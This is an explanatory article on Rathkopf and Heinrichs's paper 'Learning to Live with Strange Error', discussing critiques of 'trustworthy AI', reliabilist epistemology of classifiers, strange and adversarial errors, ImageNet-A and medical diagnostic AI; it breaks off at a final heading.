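# Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, "Learning to Live with Strange Error"

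## What the paper is and why it rejects "trustworthy AI"

*Learning to Live with Strange Error* is a paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence by the philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs. Both work at INM-7, an institute of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, and Heinrichs also belongs to the Institute for Science and Ethics in Bonn. The *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* published the paper online on 9 January 2023.

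Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that "trustworthy AI", the goal of using only AI systems that deserve trust, is a poor basis for an ethics of AI. They hold that the goal is either incoherent or dangerous if "trust" is meant in any of its ordinary senses. Taking "trustworthy" to mean "reliable" does not solve the problem, because machine-learning systems sometimes make strange errors. These are mistakes whose causes people overlook or think irrelevant, and whose results would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the truth. Nobody can foresee what such errors will look like, so when one harms a patient it may be hard to say who is to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend looking for forms of restitution that do not depend on establishing who is at fault.

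Most of the argument concerns classifiers, which are trained models that assign an input to one of a set of labels. Developers usually train a classifier on many correctly labeled examples, adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. Given a photograph of an umbrella, a good image classifier returns the label "umbrella" with a high probability, along with a probability for every other label it has learned. In a hospital, the input might be a brain scan and the labels several hundred neurological conditions.

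### The expert group's guidelines

The phrase "trustworthy AI" owes much of its currency to a committee. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had put out a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It then set seven requirements for a system to earn the name:

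- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Each requirement is broad. Robustness includes security, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, as well as a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Accountability includes audits and accessible redress. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

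Rathkopf and Heinrichs approve of much of the practical advice. Their first complaint is that the group never defined trustworthiness or explained why an ethics of AI should centre on it. Treating the seven requirements as the definition would not solve the problem, because a developer can learn from them what to do, but not why a system that meets them deserves trust rather than, say, a licence.

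The second complaint is that the group used one notion of trust for both the technology and the institutions that build, deploy and regulate it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare this to supposing that trusting a prison system means trusting a prisoner. The complaint needs a small correction, because the group did distinguish between objects of trust. Mark Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust* that it listed three: the technology itself, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider socio-technical system. But the group did not ask whether the same kind of trust could fit all three. Rathkopf and Heinrichs press that question, confining themselves to the technology.

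### The dilemma

Someone who lends a friend a car thinks it will probably come back undamaged, but also supposes that the friend wants to look after it, and not purely out of self-interest. Examples like this have led some philosophers, among them Annette Baier and Karen Jones, to make goodwill part of what trust is. If they are right, AI is not the kind of thing that can be trusted, since hardly anyone thinks that present-day systems have goodwill. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit focus instead on how trust affects people. Trusting someone makes that person readier to trust in return, which encourages further cooperation, but a classifier cannot trust anyone. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that, on either theory, the goal of trustworthy AI makes sense only to someone who attributes human social capacities to machines. This is the incoherent side of the dilemma, and it rests on anthropocentrism,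 the unjustified assumption that AI systems work as people do.

Both steps depend on what present-day systems lack, so a system with its own motives would require a new argument. There are also doubts about the argument as applied to present-day systems. Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, sides with the critics of trust in AI but notes that they have to explain away the trust that some people do feel, and that people trust other non-human things, such as animals and institutions. According to Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, Al answers that animals and institutions can at least respond in some way to those who trust them, while a narrow AI system runs its algorithm with no moral awareness.

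Ryan had reached nearly the same conclusion in 2020 by another route. He broke interpersonal trust into five components. Someone who trusts another party is confident that they will do something, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable to their actions, may feel betrayed if they fail, and believes they have a certain motive. Ryan argued that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. It has no goodwill, which "affective" theories of trust require, and nobody can hold it responsible, as "normative" theories require. It satisfies "rational" theories, which treat trust as a kind of prediction and disregard motives, but Ryan argued that these describe reliance rather than trust. He also worried that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

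Rathkopf and Heinrichs learned of Ryan's paper only after submitting their own, and they part from him on two points. Ryan was content to say that people may rely on AI, whereas they find an anthropocentric assumption hiding in the notion of reliability too. They also fault him for overlooking a theory of trust made for artefacts. (The theory appeared in a 2023 volume, three years after Ryan's paper, so the criticism is a little hard on him.)

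The theory comes from C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Most philosophers have supposed that only agents can be trusted. Nguyen describes a further kind of trust that people can also direct at objects. To trust something in this sense is to stop questioning whether it can perform its function. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about its reliability and concentrates on climbing. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to whatever appointment it shows. This kind of trust does not depend on the trusted thing's motives, so it can apply to an AI system as well as to a rope.

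Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept all this but object to the goal of making AI trustworthy in Nguyen's sense. They argue that pursuing it would be negligent, because it means working towards a state in which people can ignore what AI systems do. Their example is software that categorises people and their preferences, which needs continued scrutiny because it can entrench existing social biases.

This argument is convincing against an unquestioning attitude, but less so against the guidelines. The expert group's first requirement is human oversight, which is close to the opposite of an unquestioning attitude, so the group can hardly have meant trust in Nguyen's sense. The first complaint still stands, because it remains unclear which kind of trust the group did mean.

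Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider the reply that their objection to trustworthy AI focuses on the wrong party, since a single climber judges a rope but perhaps a whole society judges AI. They answer with what they call a simplifying assumption: if a technology deserves the trust of an entire society, it deserves the trust of at least one member, and in particular of someone who makes decisions about its deployment or regulation. No such person, they say, has a right to ignore the technology. They concede that most citizens, most of the time, should be able to trust the *system of regulation* in Nguyen's sense and get on with their lives, but they think this amounts to admitting that the technology itself is not a candidate for trust.

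That last step seems too quick. A lift is a better comparison here than a rope. Passengers ride in it without thinking about its safety because inspectors check it, but the passengers' attitude towards the lift is unquestioning whatever the reason for it. By Nguyen's definition, they trust the lift as well as the inspectorate. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that the people who build, buy or regulate AI should not trust it in this way. But it leaves open whether a physician reading a classifier's output belongs with the passengers or with the inspectors, which is what matters in a hospital.

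Rathkopf and Heinrichs also reject cultivated distrust, which they consider "equally anthropocentric, and equally mistaken". They do not explain why, but on the goodwill view distrust is also a stance towards a party with motives, and a classifier that mislabels a scan has none. Ryan also says that denying trust to AI does not mean distrusting it, and quotes Jones's remark that various forms of relying and taking for granted lie between the two. Instead of either attitude, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want rigorous analysis of the errors that a system makes.

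### Accounts that the dilemma leaves standing

The paper's case against trustworthy AI, as distinct from its idea of strange error, has drawn very little discussion in print. The most direct response to the paper is *The strangest error*, a blog post from HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, which discusses whether anyone could predict strange errors. HLRS also invited Rathkopf to speak on strange errors and machine knowledge, and its *April 14th* notice lists the paper as preparatory reading. The paper is noticeably absent from the wider debate about trust. Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) answers four critics of their own theory without citing it. *Caveat Usor* (2023), the abstract of a talk on trust in AI, has a footnote listing philosophers who reject the vocabulary of trust that omits Rathkopf and Heinrichs. Any test of the dilemma therefore has to use theories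 that other people developed without considering it.

*Caveat Usor* has an answer to the charge of negligence. It accepts Nguyen's kind of trust for AI but pairs it with "epistemic vigilance", a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. The vigilant user does not actively look for these signs, because doing so would be incompatible with trusting. This works well when a calendar shows a meeting at three in the morning, but less well for a diagnosis. People don't notice the causes of strange errors, so the input gives no warning, and the output looks absurd only to someone who already has a fair idea of the right answer.

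Medical ethicists have mostly kept the word "trust" and tried to define it more strictly. According to *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, which came out of an expert workshop, trustworthiness has become a key requirement for ethical AI, although some authors deny that technical criteria are enough to secure it. The international panel behind *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a minimal definition, in which trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretionary power over a specific health-care task. The panel wanted to promote only *warranted* trust, meaning trust with good grounds. The grounds matter even when the outcome is fine, since a patient who follows a sound system's advice merely because the app is convenient would follow a bad system's advice too.

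This definition avoids both sides of the dilemma. It does not require goodwill, and a hospital is not negligent if it grants discretion after studying a system's record and withdraws it when the record worsens. But the panel also agreed that trust leaves a person open to betrayal, and it is hard to see who would betray them. If it is the classifier, trust again requires something like goodwill, and if it is the developer or the hospital, the person was trusting them rather than the classifier.

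Song and colleagues embrace that second possibility. On their "network" account, we should assess the whole arrangement of technology, developers, professionals and socio-legal institutions. The network can be trustworthy even if the algorithm is merely reliable, provided that companies act responsibly, professionals keep to ethical standards and the law is in good order. Each part has to meet a minimum threshold, and a ranking of the relevant attributes settles conflicts between them. This account develops Rathkopf and Heinrichs's concession about regulation into a theory. Kelp and Simion, replying to an earlier version by Song, object that a network can inflict systemic racism or sexism on people even when every part of it has goodwill or works reliably.

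Kelp and Simion's own theory is the hardest for the dilemma to handle, because it doesn't require AI systems to have motives or people to stop checking them. They propose that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. On their view, a machine can have obligations because things with functions are subject to norms. A heart, for example, should pump blood by beating at a certain rate when the arteries and veins are connected in the normal way. AI systems have functions too, so there are facts about what they should do. A system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to perform its function in the way that people designed or selected it to. The norm applies only to normal functioning in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs violates no obligation by failing to guide anyone.

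J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both raised the case of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it did so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, Kelp and Simion's theory would count it as maximally trustworthy. Carter added that restricting the theory to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately would avoid this result, but would also exclude systems such as the code-writing program AlphaCode. Kelp and Simion accept the result and reply that the recommender is trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They argue that someone can likewise be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out a killing that the boss has ordered. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use such a system, but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

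The reply is consistent, but it supports much of Rathkopf and Heinrichs's case. If a fully trustworthy system can do serious harm by design, trustworthiness is not a suitable goal for an ethics of AI. The expert group also meant something different by the word, which was supposed to include respect for ethical principles.

A second objection, from Song, is that trust can end in betrayal, whereas mere reliance can end only in disappointment, and machines don't betray anyone. Kelp and Simion answer with an example from Katherine Hawley. A colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day gives others reason to predict sandwiches, but no right to them, and so no grounds for feeling betrayed when there are none. Predicting that something will happen is therefore different from expecting it because it is owed. Since functions generate norms, they say, people can have the second kind of expectation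 of an AI system. Song and colleagues disagree because they think that having an obligation requires at least some agency. The example of the heart partly supports both sides, since it shows that norms can exist without agency, but a heart that stops has malfunctioned without wronging anybody.

Kelp and Simion also have a practical motive, which is that some AI systems now diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and people who refuse to trust them will miss the benefit. For a diagnostic classifier, though, being disposed to fulfil its function means being disposed to diagnose correctly in normal conditions, which is very nearly what others mean by calling it reliable.

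## Does a low error rate justify believing a model?

Someone who calls a diagnostic system trustworthy may mean only that its answers are good grounds for belief. Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise this as an objection to their own argument, because it would avoid the whole dilemma about trust. Grounds for belief do not require goodwill, and people can have them without ceasing to check. The objection has five steps:

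1. To call a machine-learning model trustworthy is just to say that it justifies the beliefs that people base on it.
2. It is possible to quantify accurately how much justification the model gives.
3. The quantities involved are free of anthropocentric bias.
4. So calling a model trustworthy, properly understood, need not involve such bias.
5. So there is no longer any reason to doubt that trustworthy AI is a coherent goal.

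The objection concerns the beliefs of the model's users, so it applies whether or not machines can believe anything. Rathkopf and Heinrichs challenge step 2.

### What the numbers measure

Rathkopf and Heinrichs use *reliability* to mean, roughly, how often a model classifies correctly on a given distribution of test data. *Robustness* is how well its performance holds up when that distribution changes. Measures like these make up the model's *quantitative error profile*, which counts errors without describing what they are like. A human expert with a long record of predictions also has such a profile.

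A model's success rate is informative only under certain conditions, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024). Developers hold back some of their data as a test set. If the set is large and they never use it to choose between candidate models, the success rate on it will probably be close to the model's accuracy on future cases. This holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the test data, which may no longer be true after a hospital buys a new scanner.

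Step 2 treats such figures as a measure of justification, which makes it a version of reliabilism. The simplest form of reliabilism, as Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists usually count a process as reliable if it yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs in the relevant situations. The believer does not have to know how the process works, which makes the view attractive for opaque models. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who accept the output of such models have already implicitly adopted reliabilism. They compare a classifier to an expert birdwatcher who recognises a flycatcher but cannot say exactly how. A novice might correctly guess the same name, but only the expert's belief is justified.

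Rathkopf and Heinrichs illustrate the view with a disagreement between an oncologist and an AI system that have the same data. The oncologist judges that a cancer patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the system judges that she is not. Experience suggests that the oncologist gets 950 out of 1,000 such judgements right and the system 990. If step 2 is true, only the error profile matters to justification, so the belief that the patient is ineligible must be better justified than the belief that she is eligible.

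The error rates favour the system more heavily than they may seem to. Suppose the oncologist and the system have judged the same 1,000 patients on a yes-or-no question. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree 60 times, and the system is right in 50 of those cases. If the oncologist errs wherever the system does, they disagree 40 times, and the system is right every time. So when they disagree, someone who knows only their error rates should side with the system, at odds of at least five to one.

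Doctors usually know more than the records, though. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Smithsonian Magazine that if a tool misses 5 per cent of cases, a radiologist will still catch some of them, because people and machines have different kinds of intelligence. Reliabilists call a related difficulty the generality problem. One can describe the process behind a belief more or less narrowly, and its reliability varies with the description. A system that is right in 99 per cent of all cases may do much worse on patients who resemble the one being treated. Grote and colleagues report a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that only reliability in a local range of similar circumstances matters. That would help the oncologist if she could tell which patients are similar *for the system*, but people can't tell this when they can't see what causes an error.

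The oncologist example is also an odd choice. Later in the paper, Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be wildly wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. The example shows what reliabilism implies, but the argument against reliabilism needs a classifier with many labels.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

That argument comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who gave a talk in October 2020 on why reliabilism is the wrong epistemology for neural networks. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who labels photographs. When Roger sees a cube he nearly always says "cube", and when he sees something else he says so. His record suggests that he knows a cube when he sees one. But he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a glaring mistake should undermine our confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are well justified, even though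 it barely changes his success rate.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that whether we are justified in believing a model depends on the kinds of errors it makes as well as how many. An error rate seems to be enough for judging people only because we already know what kinds of errors they make. A tired radiologist may overlook a faint shadow or confuse it with a similar one, and everyone makes mistakes of that sort. But nobody in good mental health mistakes a cube for a hippopotamus in a clear photograph. We can safely leave this knowledge unstated when we cite a human success rate.

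Machines don't share that background. Anyone who reads a classifier's 99 per cent accuracy as they would read a doctor's assumes that the other 1 per cent are the kinds of mistakes humans make. This is the anthropocentrism that Rathkopf and Heinrichs find in the notion of reliability. Step 3 can stand because the bias lies in treating the number as a complete account of the classifier's reliability, not in the number itself.

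Some clinicians hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of a Danish radiology department after a newly installed system for assessing knee osteoarthritis had misclassified a patient. Staff would accept an error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans but only 6.8 per cent from AI. Some extra caution is reasonable if machine errors are harder to foresee, but a stricter limit on the number of errors gives no information about what kinds of errors they are.

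Ramón Alvarado (2022) had earlier argued, in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, that accuracy alone does not justify trust. His example comes from a real experiment with pigeons. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed pigeons slides of breast tissue and rewarded them with food for pecking one coloured button if the tissue was benign and another if it was malignant. The pigeons learned the task and also did well on slides they had never seen. Alvarado argues that even if pigeons were cheaper and more accurate than radiologists, we would not have sufficient reason to trust them the way some people propose to trust neural networks, so the same advantages are not sufficient in the case of AI. He adds that nobody has yet established that such networks are reliable enough for medical use.

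It is unclear how far we should trust this intuition. It resembles a standard objection to reliabilism, in which Norman's clairvoyant hunches are always right but he has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. Many philosophers think that Norman's beliefs are unjustified. But a hospital could test its pigeons, so it would have evidence of how reliable they are. One of Levenson and colleagues' results shows how useful such tests are. When the task was to classify suspicious masses on mammograms, the researchers tested the birds on new images, and the birds' many errors revealed that they had only memorised the training images.

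### Counting severity

Rathkopf and Heinrichs infer from Roger's case that step 2 is false. They argue that nobody can accurately quantify justification, because it also depends on the nature and magnitude of errors. This inference is hasty, since magnitude is itself a quantity.

Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that a doctor and a system both diagnose patients from a long list of diseases. The doctor makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them ordinary, and each ordinary error does 1 unit of harm. The system makes only 10 errors, but 2 of them are severe and do 100 units each. Expected harm per patient is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, added up over the kinds:

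- Doctor: 0.050 × 1 = 0.050 units
- System: (0.008 × 1) + (0.002 × 100) = 0.208 units

The system errs a fifth as often as the doctor but does about four times as much harm. It does more harm than the doctor whenever a severe error is more than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one. So Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that a success rate alone can mislead. But this comparison is entirely quantitative, and a defender of step 2 could weight errors by severity instead of counting them.

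To block that move, Rathkopf and Heinrichs must also claim that nobody can estimate the severity of errors that have not yet occurred. They argue later that strange errors are practically impossible to anticipate, but we can sometimes put an upper limit on the expected harm from an error without knowing what it will look like. We need only a figure for how bad the worst error could be. If a system has made no severe errors in *n* independent test cases, by a standard rule of thumb we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests the rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which at 100 units per error would mean six times the doctor's total harm. After 100,000 clean tests the limit on expected harm from severe errors is 0.003 units per patient, which is small beside the doctor's 0.050.

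It also requires that future patients resemble the test cases and that there are enough test cases, which may not be so for a rare disease. Grote and colleagues also note that people often use machine-learning models in environments that are unstable or that the models themselves change. The claim that measurement cannot account for unseen severity is therefore convincing when samples are small or conditions shift, but not for classifiers in general.

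### Two readings of a howler

Weighting errors by harm still doesn't fully account for Roger's case, because calling a cube a hippopotamus harms nobody. An absurd diagnosis may also be harmless if every doctor would reject it, while a mix-up between two similar-looking tumours could be fatal. The harm an error would do matters mainly when deciding whether to act on a model's answers. Smart and colleagues hold that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but not deploying the model when the moral stakes are high. For that, they want a "wrapper" of robust human processes around it.

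Humphreys seems instead to have meant that a howler is evidence that Roger lacks the concept of a cube and has been relying on some cue that usually accompanies cubes. In a well-known case from machine learning, researchers found that a classifier for telling wolves from huskies was using the snow in the background of the photographs. Once people know that, they should expect it to fail on a husky in the snow, whatever its success rate so far. On this reading, a single error can matter far more than its frequency suggests, because it changes what people should expect under new conditions.

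A reliabilist can accept much of this. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), Vandenburgh grants that a reliable model may justify a belief, but denies that the belief is knowledge if the model depends on the wrong features, because luck is then part of the process. A howler that exposed such a dependence would show that users had been lucky, but it would not show that they had been unreasonable to believe the model.

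Rathkopf has since given reasons for caution about the evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two mistakes that people make about language models. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that failure at a task always shows that the model lacks the ability in question. Asked which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", a model may choose wrongly. Yet models often do better if researchers instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The demand for an explicit verdict caused the wrong answer, rather than a lack of grammatical ability. The second mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny that a model is competent merely because it solves a problem differently from people. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method is competent at addition if the method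 works for any numbers, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums is not.

Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes a related point about fairness. Linguists routinely excuse human slips as failures of performance, so it is not obvious that they should count every slip by a model as proof of incompetence.

These arguments concern language models, but they apply to Roger too. His strange answer might come from a missing concept or from something that interferes with a sound one, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In 2023 Rathkopf called it anthropocentric to assume that machines err as people do. In 2024 he and Millière called it anthropocentric to judge machines by human standards without justifying the choice of standard. The two views are compatible, and together they rule out inferring "this classifier doesn't know what a cube is" from "no person would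 make this mistake".

### Durán's defence of reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives the fullest answer to Humphreys in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). He defends computational reliabilism, the view that an opaque algorithm can justify belief if the right indicators support its reliability. Some indicators are technical, such as accuracy and robustness tests. Others concern the scientific concepts and theories built into the algorithm, or how scientists and the public debate and test its results. Rathkopf and Heinrichs thank Durán for comments on a draft of their paper, but the preprint of his paper does not cite them.

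Humphreys called errors like Roger's "statistically insignificant but serious". Durán agrees that they are a real problem for reliabilism, and begins by separating random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a rare glitch in a sound system, and he regards it as bad luck, which is no reason to lose confidence. His first condition is to run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions and treat a serious error as systematic if it recurs. A trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so its serious errors will recur and this test will rarely class them as random.

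For systematic errors Durán offers three more conditions, each tied to a way in which an indicator can fail:

- **Conditional reliability.** A face-recognition system may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Users should then suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system, but need not abandon it for good.
- **An anti-defeat clause.** Users may keep relying on an indicator until a better one becomes available that would overturn their belief. Durán's example is a network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. An indicator based on actual theories of crime would defeat that figure.
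- **A "supercharged" social indicator.** The NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Where nobody has thought of the relevant check, debate in the scientific community can take precedence over the other indicators.

Durán thinks these conditions probably do not cover every case. He also objects that Humphreys demands too much, because if one serious error were enough to withdraw confidence in an algorithm, hardly any algorithm could keep it, and no rival epistemology would do better.

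That objection is fair to Humphreys's strictest formulation, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs don't need that formulation. They claim only that justification depends on more than the error profile. Durán's own theory implies the same, since many of his indicators are not error counts, and it rescues reliabilism by giving up the simple version in step 2.

His conditions also work best after somebody has diagnosed the fault. Users can easily suspend confidence in a face-recognition system once they know that masks cause its errors. When an error has no visible cause, the decision whether to trust the model depends mostly on the social indicator, and Grote and colleagues doubt that this indicator is adequate. They argue that computational reliabilism assumes well-ordered standards for using models, while machine learning disrupts those standards in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

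### Rathkopf's move to the workflow

Rathkopf has since adopted a form of computational reliabilism himself. *From Hallucination to Reliability*, first posted in 2025 and revised in August 2026, is about generative models. Unlike a classifier, a generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new examples, such as images or molecular structures. Rathkopf defines a hallucination as an output that unintentionally misrepresents its subject because of the model's own activity rather than bad data. He argues that hallucinations are inevitable, because no training set can determine which of an astronomical number of possible outputs are accurate.

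His solution is to assess the workflow around a model rather than the model alone. The main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and their interactions with other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the model may invent a neat, compact one for them. Its developers reduced the problem by adding training examples that show such stretches as loose loops. They did not eliminate it, so the workflow also has to catch errors:

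1. The system generates many candidate structures.
2. A ranking mechanism scores them. It uses a part of the network trained to predict errors, penalises structures in which atoms overlap, and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed, as disordered stretches do.
3. The winning structure comes with a confidence score for each local region, which warns users about the doubtful parts.

The developers checked the ranking and the confidence scores on data they had not used to train the generative component. The model still hallucinates, but scientists who heed the warnings can draw reliable conclusions from the output.

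In his closing section, Rathkopf replies to Alvarado's more recent argument that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which opaque networks rarely allow. Alvarado concludes that computational reliabilists must either open the black box or admit that their assessments are not good enough. Rathkopf answers that it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur, and to know the subject well enough to filter or qualify the results, without tracing errors to their source inside the model. He adds that a user can gain knowledge from such a workflow even without knowing that it is reliable. He concedes that it may be impossible to build one where science lacks mature knowledge of the subject.

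This mostly addresses a different case from the 2023 paper rather than revising it. Rathkopf doesn't cite that paper, and he explicitly contrasts generative models with classifiers. He worries about hallucinations because they often look plausible, while a strange error would look absurd to anyone who knew the truth. He still denies that a good track record is enough, but his attitude to reliabilism has changed. In 2023 it was the doctrine behind the faulty step 2, and now he writes that reliability turns true belief into knowledge.

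The difficulty about Roger can also arise for a whole workflow, since one that is right 99 per cent of the time is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. AlphaFold's developers could build their filters because they knew that a typical hallucination is a compact shape where there should be a loose one. A hospital can add safeguards that don't require such knowledge, such as a biopsy before surgery, and these would catch some absurd diagnoses whatever their cause. But to design a filter for a classifier's absurd errors, its developers would need to know something about what those errors look like or the conditions in which they occur.

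## What makes an error strange, and whether such errors can be predicted

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it has both *subtlety* and *radicality*. An error is subtle if it results from "perturbations to the input data" that people overlook or think irrelevant, and radical if the answer is wildly wrong by human standards. If a classifier confuses two breeds of terrier because of an invisible flaw in a photograph, the error is subtle but not radical. If it labels a cat "candle" because a large candle stands in front of the cat, the error is radical, but people can easily see what caused it.

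Strange errors overlap with the errors that adversarial examples cause. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda led a classifier to label it a gibbon with 99 per cent probability. A strange error can also happen by accident, and it must be radical, while an error caused by an adversarial example need not be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs present the panda error as very strange, but it illustrates subtlety much better than radicality, since pandas and gibbons are both furry mammals.

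A better example is a photograph of a dragonfly that a classifier labelled "manhole cover", also with 99 per cent probability, although nobody had tampered with the image. In *Percentages and reasons*, a paper on AI and the responsibility of doctors, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) take this example from Rathkopf and Heinrichs.

Subtle changes to an image can still affect people. Google DeepMind (2024) showed volunteers pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. In one pair, the alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 levels and caused a neural network to label one copy "truck" and the other "cat". When asked questions such as which copy was more cat-like, people picked the one altered toward the category in the question more than half the time. So "unnoticeable" has to mean that people can't consciously detect the change.

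### The photographs in ImageNet-A

The dragonfly comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers get wrong. Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe it as a hand-picked subset of ImageNet, the large database on which developers often train such classifiers. In fact Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered new pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, because the original ImageNet test set was too small to supply enough hard ones. They proceeded in four steps:

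1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels so that confusing any two would be egregious. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier says little about a classifier's faults, whereas mistaking a Persian cat for a candle says a lot.
2. They ran the pictures through two versions of a standard classifier, ResNet-50. They deleted every picture that either version got right, or for which either gave the correct label a probability above 15 per cent.
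3. They allowed each particular confusion to appear at most 15 times.
4. Graduate students picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the labelled things.

For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures in total. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90 per cent of normal ImageNet pictures with the same 200 labels right. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2 per cent right. A larger model of a newer type, a vision transformer, got 28.2 per cent right in 2021 figures. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90 per cent.

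These scores show that different models share weaknesses, but not how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because the collection was designed to contain only failures. Not all the failures are radical. One of the most common confusions before the third step was between a Persian cat and a lynx.

ImageNet-A also exposes a flaw in the definition, which refers to perturbations. The dragonfly photograph is not an altered version of another image, so it contains no perturbation. The definition works better if it refers instead to features of the input that people overlook or think irrelevant, whether or not anyone put them there. Even then, many of the features are visible. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Someone who knows this can understand why a classifier would label a picture of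 a feeder "hummingbird".

### Two explanations of radical errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain radicality by how people and models order the possible labels. For people, two labels are close together if they name similar things, so someone who misidentifies a hippopotamus might say "elephant". A model's probabilities also order the labels, but its second most probable label for a cube might be "hippopotamus". Rathkopf and Heinrichs allow that a model may reproduce the human order under some conditions, but don't think we can expect this in general.

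Models often arrange labels much as people do, as the Persian cats and lynxes suggest. Misleading cues, such as the snow behind the wolves, could instead explain the radical errors, since a classifier that relies on them could err wildly even if its arrangement of labels were similar to ours. Hendrycks and colleagues describe footage of a swimming alligator in which the label changed from frame to frame, and the wrong answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". If a fixed but inhuman order of labels were the whole cause, one would expect the wrong answers to be more consistent.

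Both causes would leave traces that people could study. An odd order of labels would show up as a repeated confusion in the model's record of mistakes, and a misleading cue would show up as failures wherever it appeared. This is a reason to doubt that strange errors are entirely unpredictable.

### Radical by a doctor's standards

The paper's main medical example is an imagined system that has learned to recognise hundreds of neurological problems from scans. A patient has a brain tumour, but the system diagnoses meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in the data. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider this a strange error.

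Mistaking a brain tumour for meningitis is not obviously a radical error. Both can cause headaches, vomiting and seizures, and cancer that has spread to the membranes around the brain can look much like an infection of those membranes on a scan, so a neurologist might well consider both. But if the scan shows a large solid mass, "meningitis" would be a baffling answer. How radical the error is therefore depends on the scan and on whether the person judging it is a neurologist or a layperson.

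The same point applies to Rathkopf and Heinrichs's doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong. The doubt is reasonable if radicality is the distance between the label given and the correct one. But their definition requires only that people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong, and a doctor would surely find "no tumour" radically wrong for a scan with an enormous and obvious one. Judging the answer against the particular case would bring yes-or-no systems back within the scope of the argument, which matters because, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs note, they include some prominent examples of medical AI.

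Rathkopf and Heinrichs infer that medical AI will face many strange errors in the coming years. They cite Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, who argue that medical AI is especially open to adversarial attack because medical data are scattered among institutions and hospitals find it hard to update their infrastructure. This is weak support, because such errors occur only if someone attacks the system, and an attacker who wanted a false diagnosis to go unnoticed would choose a plausible one. Accidental changes in the data are a more likely source of strange errors. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a new imaging device or a different contrast medium can make a scan differ from the training data in ways that a physician can't see.

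### Experiments on predicting misclassifications

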